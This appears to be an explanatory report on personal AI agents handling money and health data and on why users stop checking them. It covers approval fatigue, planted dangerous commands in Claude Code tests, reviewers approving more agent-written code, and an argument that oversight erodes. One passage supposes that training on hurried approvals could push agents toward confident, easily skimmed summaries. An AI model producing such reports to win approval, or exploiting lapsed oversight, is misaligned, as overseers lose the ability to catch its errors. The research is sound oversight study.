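# Personal AI agents for health monitoring and money: what happens when users stop checking the results

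## What do personal AI agents now do with people's health data and money?

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Unlike a plain chatbot, it has tools, so it can plan a series of steps and then take them, such as searching a shop, reading a bank feed or placing a trade. During 2026 the makers of the biggest chatbots, along with at least one large American stockbroker, began connecting this software to ordinary people's bank accounts, payment cards, brokerage accounts and medical records. Most of the connections only let the software read. A few let it spend or trade, and OpenAI and Robinhood, which offer two of those, have announced plans to let it act on orders that the customer gives in advance. Automatic payments, online investment services and insulin pumps had already raised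 the question of whether customers stop checking the results, and what they lose if they do.

Ruth, an invented user, drives a bus, takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure and is never sure her pay will last the month. She links her bank account and smartwatch to an AI agent on her phone and asks it where last month's money went. The following week, she tells it to find a home blood-pressure cuff for under $60 and buy it. This is delegation, because she has handed over both a task and the authority to decide how to do it, including which shop and model to choose. Before paying, the agent shows her the basket and she presses a button to approve the purchase. Her consent to that single step is an action approval. By the autumn she is tired of asking each time, so she tells the agent to move anything above $800 into savings every payday, and to check her pulse and sleep every morning and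 tell her if something is off. These are standing instructions, which the agent carries out repeatedly without a new request.

On payday, Ruth's agent sends a message saying that it moved $140 and found nothing unusual overnight. This message is the agent's report, its own account of what it did, and it may be wrong. If Ruth opens her banking app to see whether the $140 reached her savings and the rent still went through, she is making an outcome check, a comparison of what happened with what she wanted. The bank statement is an independent record because it does not pass through the agent. For her blood pressure, a reading from the cuff would serve the same purpose. Approval and checking catch different mistakes. Ruth can approve a sensible-looking cuff and receive one that does not fit her arm, which she could not have discovered before approving it, however careful she was. The agent's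 report may not reveal a mistake either. If the agent misread her balance, both the transfer and the report will be based on the same error.

### From asking to standing instructions

Ruth asked a question, connected her data, let the agent act once, and then left a standing instruction. People can take these steps in any order, and many will stop at asking. But with each step, they are less likely to notice a mistake unless they deliberately check. When Ruth types a question, she knows which facts she supplied, and she reads the answer before acting on it. Once she has connected her accounts, she no longer sees what information goes in. When she lets the agent act, a mistake can become a charge on her card. She is present if the agent acts just once, but she may be asleep when it follows a standing instruction.

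Many people already ask ChatGPT about their health and money. More than 40 million people a day were consulting it about health in January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly figure above 300 million by July. In May, more than 200 million people a month were asking about money, including budgeting, investments and future plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). These are OpenAI's own counts of people who ask. Someone who once asked about a headache presumably counts the same as someone who uploads every blood test, and neither OpenAI announcement gives the number of people who went on to link an account.

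Most of the new products connect to a user's existing data. Finances in ChatGPT lets customers link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial accounts. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or change anything in an account.

An example on the launch page shows the difference that connecting accounts makes. A user asks for a plan to save a little more. Without account data, ChatGPT offers general tips, such as cutting takeaways from five a week to two. With the data, it uses the person's own spending between 1 February and 9 May to propose a monthly cap for each category, and calculates a total saving of about $705 a month. That total is too high. Dining came to about $1,620 over those fourteen weeks, or roughly $500 a month, so the proposed $450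 cap saves about $50, not the $200 in the plan. The savings for shopping, transport and groceries are overstated in the same way, and the plan's own spending figures support a total of only $235 to $345 a month. ChatGPT then recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. One example on a product page doesn't measure how often such errors occur, but it shows how an error in reading the data can be harmless until someone sets up a standing transfer based on the advice.

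Anthropic released a test version of its rival product, Claude Personal Finance, on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also connects through Plaid and has read-only access, so it cannot move or invest money. Claude can sort up to two years of transactions into categories, list upcoming bills, and flag duplicate charges or subscriptions whose price has risen gradually. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), it cannot see investment holdings, which gives it a narrower view of users' finances than ChatGPT has. Anthropic advises users to verify important figures, which is sound advice for either product given the arithmetic above.

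Health in ChatGPT also has read-only access to the health data users connect. A user can connect Apple Health (and, through it, watches and fitness apps), the records of supported US hospital systems, and two private health companies, One Medical and Function Health. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health. When a user asks it to update a medication list, it changes only a profile inside ChatGPT. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

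ChatGPT may also message users without being asked. It may send what OpenAI calls proactive updates, for instance when a new medical record comes in or when it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data. This means it monitors the user's health, even if it only produces messages. A user could easily come to assume that no message means they are healthy, which OpenAI does not promise.

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission before using connected health data in an answer, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". Users can still choose to be asked every time, but they now have to find that option themselves. OpenAI also made connected data available in any conversation, after learning that more than 70% of its early testers' health conversations took place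 outside the special health area. Someone choosing a restaurant may now get an answer that draws on an allergy in their medical record. This is convenient, but an outdated entry can also appear in an answer when the user isn't thinking about medicine. OpenAI gives the example of a drug that remains listed after the patient has stopped taking it, and tells users to check important details against the original source.

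### Agents that spend and trade

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, lets OpenAI's personal agents, called "dots", make purchases for a user. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once, and the agent then finds the goods. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Ruth could use that record to check what she agreed to, but she would still need her card statement to check what she was charged, and she would need to open the parcel to check what arrived.

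OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point, but OpenAI does not expect to keep the check in that form. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) quotes the company as looking forward to users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" after setting spending limits, categories or time periods. That would move the Wallet from single actions to standing instructions. Businesses may slow this change. United Airlines announced in the same week that it would block agents from booking tickets, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and Constantin reports that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too.

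In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. On 29 September it announced Robinhood Agents, which brings this ability to its ordinary app for people with no technical knowledge. The customer names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or another laboratory, and gives orders in plain English, such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example from a demonstration reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer must approve each trade unless they switch that requirement off. Robinhood (2026) also announced a planned feature called Loops, which it describes as a "standing, ongoing instruction" for the agent to carry out around the clock. One of its examples is a strategy that looks for opportunities overnight, "while you sleep".

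| Product | Open to | What it can change | Furthest step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances in ChatGPT | US Plus and Pro subscribers | Nothing in the accounts | Connecting data | OpenAI |
| Claude Personal Finance | US Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers (beta) | Nothing in the accounts | Connecting data | Keverenge |
| Health in ChatGPT | Eligible US users, free and paid | Only its own profile of the user | Connecting data, with unprompted updates | OpenAI |
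| ChatGPT Wallet | US Pro subscribers aged 18 and over | Buys goods, one approval per purchase | Acting once | Constantin |
| Robinhood Agents | Eligible US customers | Trades in a dedicated account | Acting once; standing instructions when Loops arrives | Robinhood |

It is easier to say how many people have gone this far with trading than with anything else. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents, all through the more technical route. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 29 million customers Roberts mentions. He expected all 29 million customers to get the in-app version that same week, while Robinhood's own announcement described it as "coming soon". Robinhood also reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these transactions, but a tool use can be as little as a price lookup, so the number of trades is probably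 far smaller. Still, nearly 200 uses per account per day, or about one every seven minutes around the clock, is more than any customer is going to read through.

An estimated 11 million UK adults are likely to use autonomous financial AI, according to a survey. This figure measures intentions, which depend a good deal on the task.

### What people want to hand over, and what they want to keep

The most direct evidence on this comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey took place between April and July 2026 and used 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario per area, for a total of 2,601 judgments. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0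 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

Travel had the highest average, 2.40, and mental health the lowest, 1.51. Personal finance (2.07) and physical health (1.95) were both near the middle of the scale, "a moderate amount", but people were more divided about finance. Of the finance answers, 17.0% were for the AI doing everything, the third-highest share of any area, and 18.7% were for it doing nothing, the second-highest. For physical health, only 10.4% were for complete automation.

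Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, one more point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting to delegate about half a point more. Expecting to save money had a small positive effect. Worry about privacy was strongest for finance and mental health, but it had almost no effect on delegation. Respondents who had already used AI for a task also wanted to hand over more of it. Relying on AI may make further reliance easier, or keen people may have tried AI first. The survey asked each person only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

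Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. They conclude from the answers that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". About a quarter of the usable replies were mixed in this way, asking the AI both to carry out the task and to assist the person with it. Only 8.8% of the replies explicitly insisted on review, approval, override or the final say, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or confirmation that something had been done. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof.

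Respondents were not prompted to think about oversight, so those who did not mention it were not necessarily rejecting it, and those who wanted no AI at all never saw the question. Even so, the results fit a weaker interpretation than the one Wheeler and colleagues give, which is that many people like the idea of staying involved, but few of them think of checking afterwards without being prompted. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts (88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI), and everyone was judging an imagined agent, with no experience of it failing them or working well for six months.

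### What users stand to gain

People have good reasons to delegate some of this work. Ruth manages her finances badly because she does it when she's tired. An agent that reads every transaction will catch a second charge for the same streaming service, which she probably won't. Her doctor sees her for only a few minutes a year, and she has better things to do than study a chart of her resting heart rate. Software can check it every day, as thoroughly on day 300 as on day one. The benefit is less certain for trading, because watching a market all night is only as useful as the strategy behind it.

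Agents can also advise the many households that would never pay a financial planner and the many patients who leave an appointment without having understood it. One early tester told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline and summaries to share with a physical therapist. Another reported using it to work out a realistic monthly plan for paying off a mortgage. OpenAI chose these testimonials, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. OpenAI also built a test of difficult personal finance tasks with the help of more than 50 finance professionals. The default model scored 79 out of 100, and the best model scored 82.5.

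The companies promise to save users time but have published little that measures time saved in personal use. The amount people would pay is a rough substitute. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, the median respondent would pay $5 a month for an automated version of a personal finance task, and the same for a physical health task. Across all areas, about three in ten answers were zero.

### The older machines

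Products that are a few weeks or months old provide no evidence of what their users do after three years, but older kinds of automation have done some of the same jobs for much longer. The simplest is the automatic payment, an instruction to a bank or card company to pay a bill whenever it falls due. Another is the robo-adviser, an online service that invests a customer's money by fixed rules, without a language model. It asks about the customer's age, goals and tolerance for losses, buys a matching mix of funds, and trades to restore that mix when price changes alter it. Both are standing instructions, and both have been around long enough for people to forget that they set them up.

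The health technologies most similar to personal AI agents are used in diabetes care. A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the arm or belly. It estimates blood sugar every few minutes, sends the reading to a phone or receiver, and triggers an alarm if the value is too high or too low. Because the sensor measures fluid under the skin, its readings lag behind blood sugar by some minutes and can be wrong. Wearers can check them independently by testing a drop of blood from a fingertip on a test strip. Automated insulin delivery systems connect the sensor to an insulin pump and use an algorithm to adjust the dose as readings change, including at night. Most of these systems still need the wearer to enter meals.

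None of these machines is an AI agent. A robo-adviser cannot choose to try a new kind of investment, and an insulin pump does not interpret language, so their failure rates provide little evidence of how often a language model will make mistakes. Their users' behavior is a better guide to how people will use agents. Someone who wears an insulin pump to bed is in much the same position that Robinhood intends for the owner of a Loop. The system acts overnight, it was right the day before, and the person can choose whether to check it in the morning.

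## Why do people stop checking an agent that usually works?

Ruth opened her banking app the first three times her agent moved money into savings, and each transfer was correct. By spring, she only read the agent's message on payday and didn't open the app. She never decided to stop checking, but each check that found nothing wrong made the next one seem less worth the trouble.

The value of checking an agent's work is the chance of an error times the loss that catching it would prevent, minus the effort of looking. Suppose a bad transfer would cost Ruth a $35 overdraft fee. If she expects one transfer in ten to go wrong, a check is worth $3.50 before counting her time. After months of correct transfers, she might expect one in 200 to go wrong, which makes a check worth about 18 cents, too little for most people to bother opening a banking app.

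This reasoning is sensible but incomplete. A run of good paydays is evidence that the agent handles ordinary paydays well, but it gives Ruth little idea of what the agent will do when her employer changes the pay date. A mistake in a standing instruction also repeats, so if nobody is checking, she may pay the fee several times. Once she has stopped checking, she still counts each payday as a success if she hears of no problem, although she no longer knows whether it was one.

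Meanwhile, Ruth turns her attention to things that still need it and loses track of the account. In the autumn she could have given her balance to within $50 and named the bills due that week. Researchers who study automation call this knowledge situation awareness, and Ruth had it because she did the work herself. When the agent misreads her balance, she no longer knows enough to notice the error. She finds out when the rent payment fails, and then has to work out what the agent did, when it started, and how much the account should have held.

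The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation. But the better the machine is, the less practice and current knowledge those people have when they need to take over. They may also lose the skill itself, though more slowly. Bainbridge was writing about trained operators whose job was to watch, whereas Ruth has no training and has to fit any checking around driving a bus.

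### Not looking, and looking but believing the agent

Ruth's lapse is an example of automation complacency, since she monitors the system less because it has usually worked. Automation bias is a different failure, in which someone sees an independent record but gives more weight to the system's report. Ruth would show this bias if she opened her banking app, saw that no money had reached her savings, and assumed the bank was slow because the agent had reported the transfer complete. She would also show it if she dismissed a high reading on her blood pressure cuff because the agent had found nothing unusual overnight.

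In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems that both stem from where people direct their attention. In their account, complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring, and experts show it as well as novices. Automation bias can make a person miss something the machine failed to flag, or act on something it got wrong. A reminder to open the banking app might prevent the first error but not the second.

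Either failure can lead to overreliance, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats as a behavior rather than a feeling. Under the usual definition, which the paper gives, people overrely when they adopt a wrong output or delegate a task they should not have delegated. Overreliance is separate from trust. Ruth might distrust her agent and still not check it because she is exhausted, while someone who trusts an agent completely might check it out of habit. A survey question about trust is therefore a poor measure of overreliance.

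To measure reliance properly, researchers need to establish when the agent was wrong and count how often people went along with it. They should also count how often people rejected the agent when it was right, because underreliance is also a problem, and a user who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Judging whether the agent was right is easy enough for a bank transfer, which either arrived or did not, but much harder for advice about whether to change jobs.

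Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of problems caused by AI systems. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025, and counted a case only if all three agreed that someone had relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such cases grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade. These findings are reason enough to take the problem seriously, but they can't show how often overreliance happens, since nobody files a report when they skip a check and nothing goes wrong.

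### Forty people in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions at a simple flight simulator on a PC. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

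For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. In a second arrangement, participants only had to monitor the routine, with no steering or fuel to manage. They caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

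The second result is more useful for thinking about AI agents. Participants could monitor a dull, dependable system for a while, but they did it badly when they had something else to do, and people buy AI agents so that they can do something else. The comparison also suggests that steadiness matters as well as reliability, because the group with constant automation included people whose automation was consistently poor. People seem to have formed a view of the machine within 20 minutes and then stopped updating that view. However, these were short laboratory sessions with nothing at stake, and Parasuraman and colleagues measured failures to notice problems, which is complacency rather than automation bias.

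### What programmers do after hundreds of sessions

The best records of people supervising AI agents come from programming, where millions of people have used agents long enough to form habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on logs from Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

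Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced people did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". On this reading, they no longer approve every step but watch the work, ready to step in when it goes wrong.

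This reading is plausible but has some weak points. Someone who approves each action has no need to interrupt, because they can say no at the next request. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore be objections that users would once have made by refusing a request. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. And people interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had got enough help to carry on alone. The rise in automatic approval is also hard to interpret, because the product started everyone on manual approval and some people were only changing a setting they had never liked.

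Six months later, the company published less encouraging figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of the agent's permission requests. It also reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

This is what people mean by approval fatigue, in which users consent to requests without reading them because there are so many. But 97% is not proof of it. If 97 requests in every 100 are harmless, a user who reads each one with care will approve 97. The same people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them, so they had not lost the ability to say no. A plan arrives rarely and has real choices in it, while the hundredth request to run a routine command has almost none. (Rejecting a plan may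 also mean only that the user prefers another approach, and a permission request leaves little room for taste.)

To test whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

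The fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. By the end, testers were refusing dangerous commands hardly more often than real users refuse ordinary requests. The comparison is rough because the groups are different, but it suggests that late in a session, testers' answers depended very little on what they were asked to approve.

The 17% matters at least as much, because it means roughly five testers in six missed the danger near the start, before fatigue could explain much. They may have brought habits from earlier work, failed to recognise the command as dangerous, or reasoned that they had nothing to lose in a stranger's test environment. People might well take more care with their own projects. Anthropic was making a case for replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The numbers are still the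 clearest direct measurement of approval fatigue with an AI agent.

### Rising approval in code review

A test session lasts a few hours at most, but Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers for up to six months in *Habituation at the Gate*. The programmers repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, completing 11,429 reviews in all. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same period, their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

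In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June while approval of agents' code rose, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The shift also varied among reviewers, with about half becoming more approving, 28% becoming less so, and the rest not changing.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after a series of good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose the most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned that the agents were good, they would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

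Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers checked less carefully. A comment usually points out a problem, so a reviewer who inspects good code thoroughly will also write fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving, and that the makers updated the agents during 2025. They tried to distinguish better code from less careful checking by comparing the effect of each reviewer's experience with the effect of the calendar date, and found that experience mattered and the date hardly did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions and received better code as a result.

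*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews, reports the same rise in approval but no significant steady decline in how varied, technically specific or constructive the comments were. This is some further reason to doubt that reviewers had stopped reviewing carefully, since we would expect careless reviewers to write blander comments. A subtler analysis, which turns sentences into numbers that represent their meaning, did find that individual reviewers' style drifted with experience. This may be because they got bored or because they learned what is worth mentioning.

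### Keeping people involved in everyday tasks

The obvious response to all this is to keep people involved. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of doing so, using tasks much more like Ruth's than programming is. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5, a now very dated language model. Everyone did the same six tasks, including exchanging currency, booking a flight, setting an alarm and paying a $12,000 credit card debt out of savings. The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step.

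He and colleagues split the participants into four groups. One group left both planning and execution to the assistant. Another could edit the plan, a third could approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, and the last could do both. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan and, later, whether they trusted the execution. The researchers then checked whether that trust was deserved, counting it as calibrated if the person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one.

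Involvement did not improve calibrated trust in the plans, which averaged between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four groups. Three of the six original plans were good and three had flaws, so a participant who trusted all of them without reading them would have scored 0.50. The credit card plan was one of the flawed ones, yet 79% and 89% of participants in the two groups that could not edit it trusted it.

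Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average they made the plans slightly worse, mainly by changing good ones. The original plan for the alarm was perfect, and the alarm came out right for 95% and 89% of people in the two groups that couldn't edit plans, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan combined two transactions into one step and the assistant always missed one of them, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit that plan got a correct result.

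Approving each step clearly helped with one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, this raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though most of them still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly. People who were more involved found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the stage they had worked on.

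People who had used automatic assistants more before the study were somewhat worse at telling correct executions from incorrect ones. The correlation was small (about −0.2), but it was the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity improved judgment. One participant admitted to having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", which is consistent with most of the results.

GPT-3.5's error rates are a poor guide to those of the agents people use in late 2026, and a half-hour simulation cannot show anyone's vigilance fading over months. The simulation does show that users can approve steps without exercising judgment, so someone who approves every step may be overrelying on the agent from the first day. He and colleagues also found that the assistant produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was flawless, errors that only a check of the outcome would have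 caught.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) presents the most pessimistic argument, which is that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Companies and lawmakers count on human oversight to make agents safe. But supervisors have to track a long, fast stream of plans and actions while doing their own work. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well. The more they let the agent do, the less they know about what is happening, and the less they practice the judgment that oversight requires.

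Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may push agents toward confident, easily skimmed summaries, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries would make it easier still to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues base this idea on related findings, such as people's preference for chatbots that agree with them.

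They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while it is already carrying out a plan. They doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people rarely read them closely and may trust a system more just because it offers them.

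There is much stronger evidence that people oversee agents less, and less well, as they go on using them than that supervising damages their capacity to supervise. The testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands are good evidence of the decline in oversight, at least within a session, and the code reviewers are suggestive evidence of it over months. For the claim about damaged capacity, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, including essay writing. In the 1993 experiment, people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that poor monitoring came from divided attention rather than reduced capacity. Anthropic's testers might have done as well after a break as they had at the start, but the published results do not include a test of that.

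The difference matters for someone like Ruth because a well-timed reason to look could bring her attention back if it has only moved on, but if her judgment has decayed, she could look at the error and not recognize it.

### The case for checking less

Another view is that people are mostly sensible to check less. Few people re-add a supermarket receipt by hand, and checking every automatic payment forever would waste time. Once an agent has earned some trust, people can better spend their limited attention on whatever is less dependable. If that trust is justified, they should intervene less while getting better results. This happened among Anthropic's own staff between August and December 2025, when Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled and the average number of times they had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

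But programmers have advantages that Ruth lacks. They can run the code to see whether it works, usually within minutes, and they can often undo a mistake. Anthropic points out that in medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. The typical turn in Claude Code also lasts only about 45 seconds, so programmers are often still at the screen and can interrupt the agent.

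Anthropic's data is reassuring mostly because experienced programmers who turn off approvals can watch the agent work instead. If Ruth turns off approvals for a transfer that runs at 3 a.m., she will be asleep and unable to watch it, so she would have to check her account afterwards to replace the oversight she gave up.

Ruth also has worse evidence of the agent's reliability than a programmer does. Trusting the agent is rational only if she has some way of knowing it is dependable. If she sees only the agent's reports, her confidence will grow at the same rate whether the transfers are right or wrong.

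### What would settle it

When people check an agent less often or approve more of its actions, they may have sensibly adjusted to its reliability, or they may have stopped paying attention. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the agent was wrong over the same period, data that Yu and colleagues lacked. They would also need to see how people respond when the stakes rise or the agent makes a mistake. Only those who have sensibly adjusted should become more careful.

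| What to measure | Result if people are adjusting sensibly | Result if attention has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's true error rate, alongside how often people check | Checking falls only as errors fall | Checking falls even if errors do not |
| Errors that researchers plant, some costly and some trivial | People still catch most of the costly ones | People miss both kinds about equally |
| Checks on a $2,000 payment and on a $20 one | Many more checks on the large payment | Little difference |
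| Checks after a visible mistake or a major update | A rise, then a slow decline | Little change |
| Catching planted errors after a day's rest | About the same as before | Better than before |

The last row would also help to test Mitchell and colleagues' claim. If people catch more errors after a rest, they were tired or bored. If they don't, and they still miss costly errors even when asked to look carefully, that would be evidence of lasting damage to their judgment.

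Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, timing how long people take to review, and tracking how often people overrule the agent or ask for more information. The last two measures are each ambiguous alone. A shorter review may be careless or practiced, and people overrule a good agent less often because it makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors are more informative because the researcher knows the right answer.

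Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command is the closest study to this so far, but it planted only one serious error per person, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A personal finance version could also change only the text. With Ruth's consent to a study of some kind, the agent would move the correct $140 on payday but report that it had moved $410. The researchers would record whether she questioned the message, whether she opened her banking app first, and how both changed between the second payday and the fortieth.

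## What goes wrong when nobody reviews automated money decisions?

Long before AI agents, millions of people set up automatic payment for their bills and stopped looking at them. Records from utilities and card companies show how people's spending changes when they no longer have to look at it, even if every payment goes through correctly.

### Bills that nobody opens

A household that pays its electricity bill by hand has to see the total first. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) tested whether people use more electricity once they no longer have to look. It used data from 1994 to 2010 from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. The data included more than 14 million monthly records from homes and 3 million from businesses, according to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015).

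Sexton measured how much customers' use changed after they enrolled in automatic payment, then subtracted the change over the same period among customers who had not enrolled. If use rose by 6% among those who enrolled and 2% among those who did not, Sexton would attribute the difference of 4 percentage points to automatic payment. This method controls for permanent differences between the groups, such as larger houses, and for anything that affected everyone, such as a hot summer.

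In Sexton's study of automatic bill payment, homes used 4.0% more electricity after enrolling, and businesses up to 8.1% more. Low-income customers who joined a budget billing program, which smooths out seasonal peaks in the monthly bill, used 6.7% more. Sexton attributes the increases to customers behaving as if electricity were cheaper when they don't see the price. On a $120 monthly bill, 4% is about $5.

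Customers chose when to enroll, which weakens the comparison. Someone might set up automatic payments in the same month that a baby arrives or an elderly parent moves in, and the electricity used for extra laundry would then look like an effect of automatic payment. The rise under budget billing fits Sexton's explanation, but customers also chose to enroll in budget billing.

Wichman (2017), in *Information Provision and Consumer Behavior*, studied households whose water bills began arriving every month instead of every two months. The households had not chosen the change, which avoids the problem with Sexton's data. They used 3.5% to 5% more water after the switch, although they should have used less if seeing a bill makes people economize. Wichman attributes this to infrequent bills, which give people a distorted idea of what they use and pay. These households had apparently been limiting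 their use more than they needed to. This result is compatible with Sexton's if people who rarely see a bill act on a guess, which can be too high or too low.

The household did get electricity for the extra $5, and automatic payment also protects people from late fees. Someone like Ruth, who is often short of time and money, could easily be better off overall.

### Subscriptions that nobody uses

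Forgotten subscriptions are a clearer case of waste, since a person can pay every month and get nothing. But payment records don't show whether a subscriber still wants the service, so *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) looks at what happens when a subscriber's payment card changes.

A subscription normally continues if the subscriber does nothing. But when a card expires or its owner loses it, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service. Einav and colleagues used records from a large American card network for August 2017 to December 2021 to study ten popular services, which they could not name. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose cards changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

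About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a card change. It's reasonable to think the card change caused the increase, because cards expire on a schedule that has nothing to do with whether someone still wants a streaming service. People also left in large numbers when their own card changed, whether that was after 6 months or after 18.

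A wholesale switch to another card is unlikely, because people's grocery spending on the new card was the same as on the old one, and fuel spending was within 0.2%. They may have moved only the subscription to another card, but Einav and colleagues couldn't check this directly because they couldn't link different accounts belonging to the same person.

To estimate how much sellers gain, Einav and colleagues built a simple model of a subscriber. Let *v* be what the service is worth to the subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It changes from month to month:

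*v*(this month) = *ρ* × *v*(last month) + a random change

The number *ρ* sets how much of last month's value carries over. A subscriber who pays attention cancels as soon as *v* falls below zero. In the model, subscribers always pay attention when their card changes, but in an ordinary month they do so only with probability *λ* (lambda). The researchers chose the values of *ρ*, *λ* and a third number, for how keen new subscribers are, that best reproduced the cancellations in the data.

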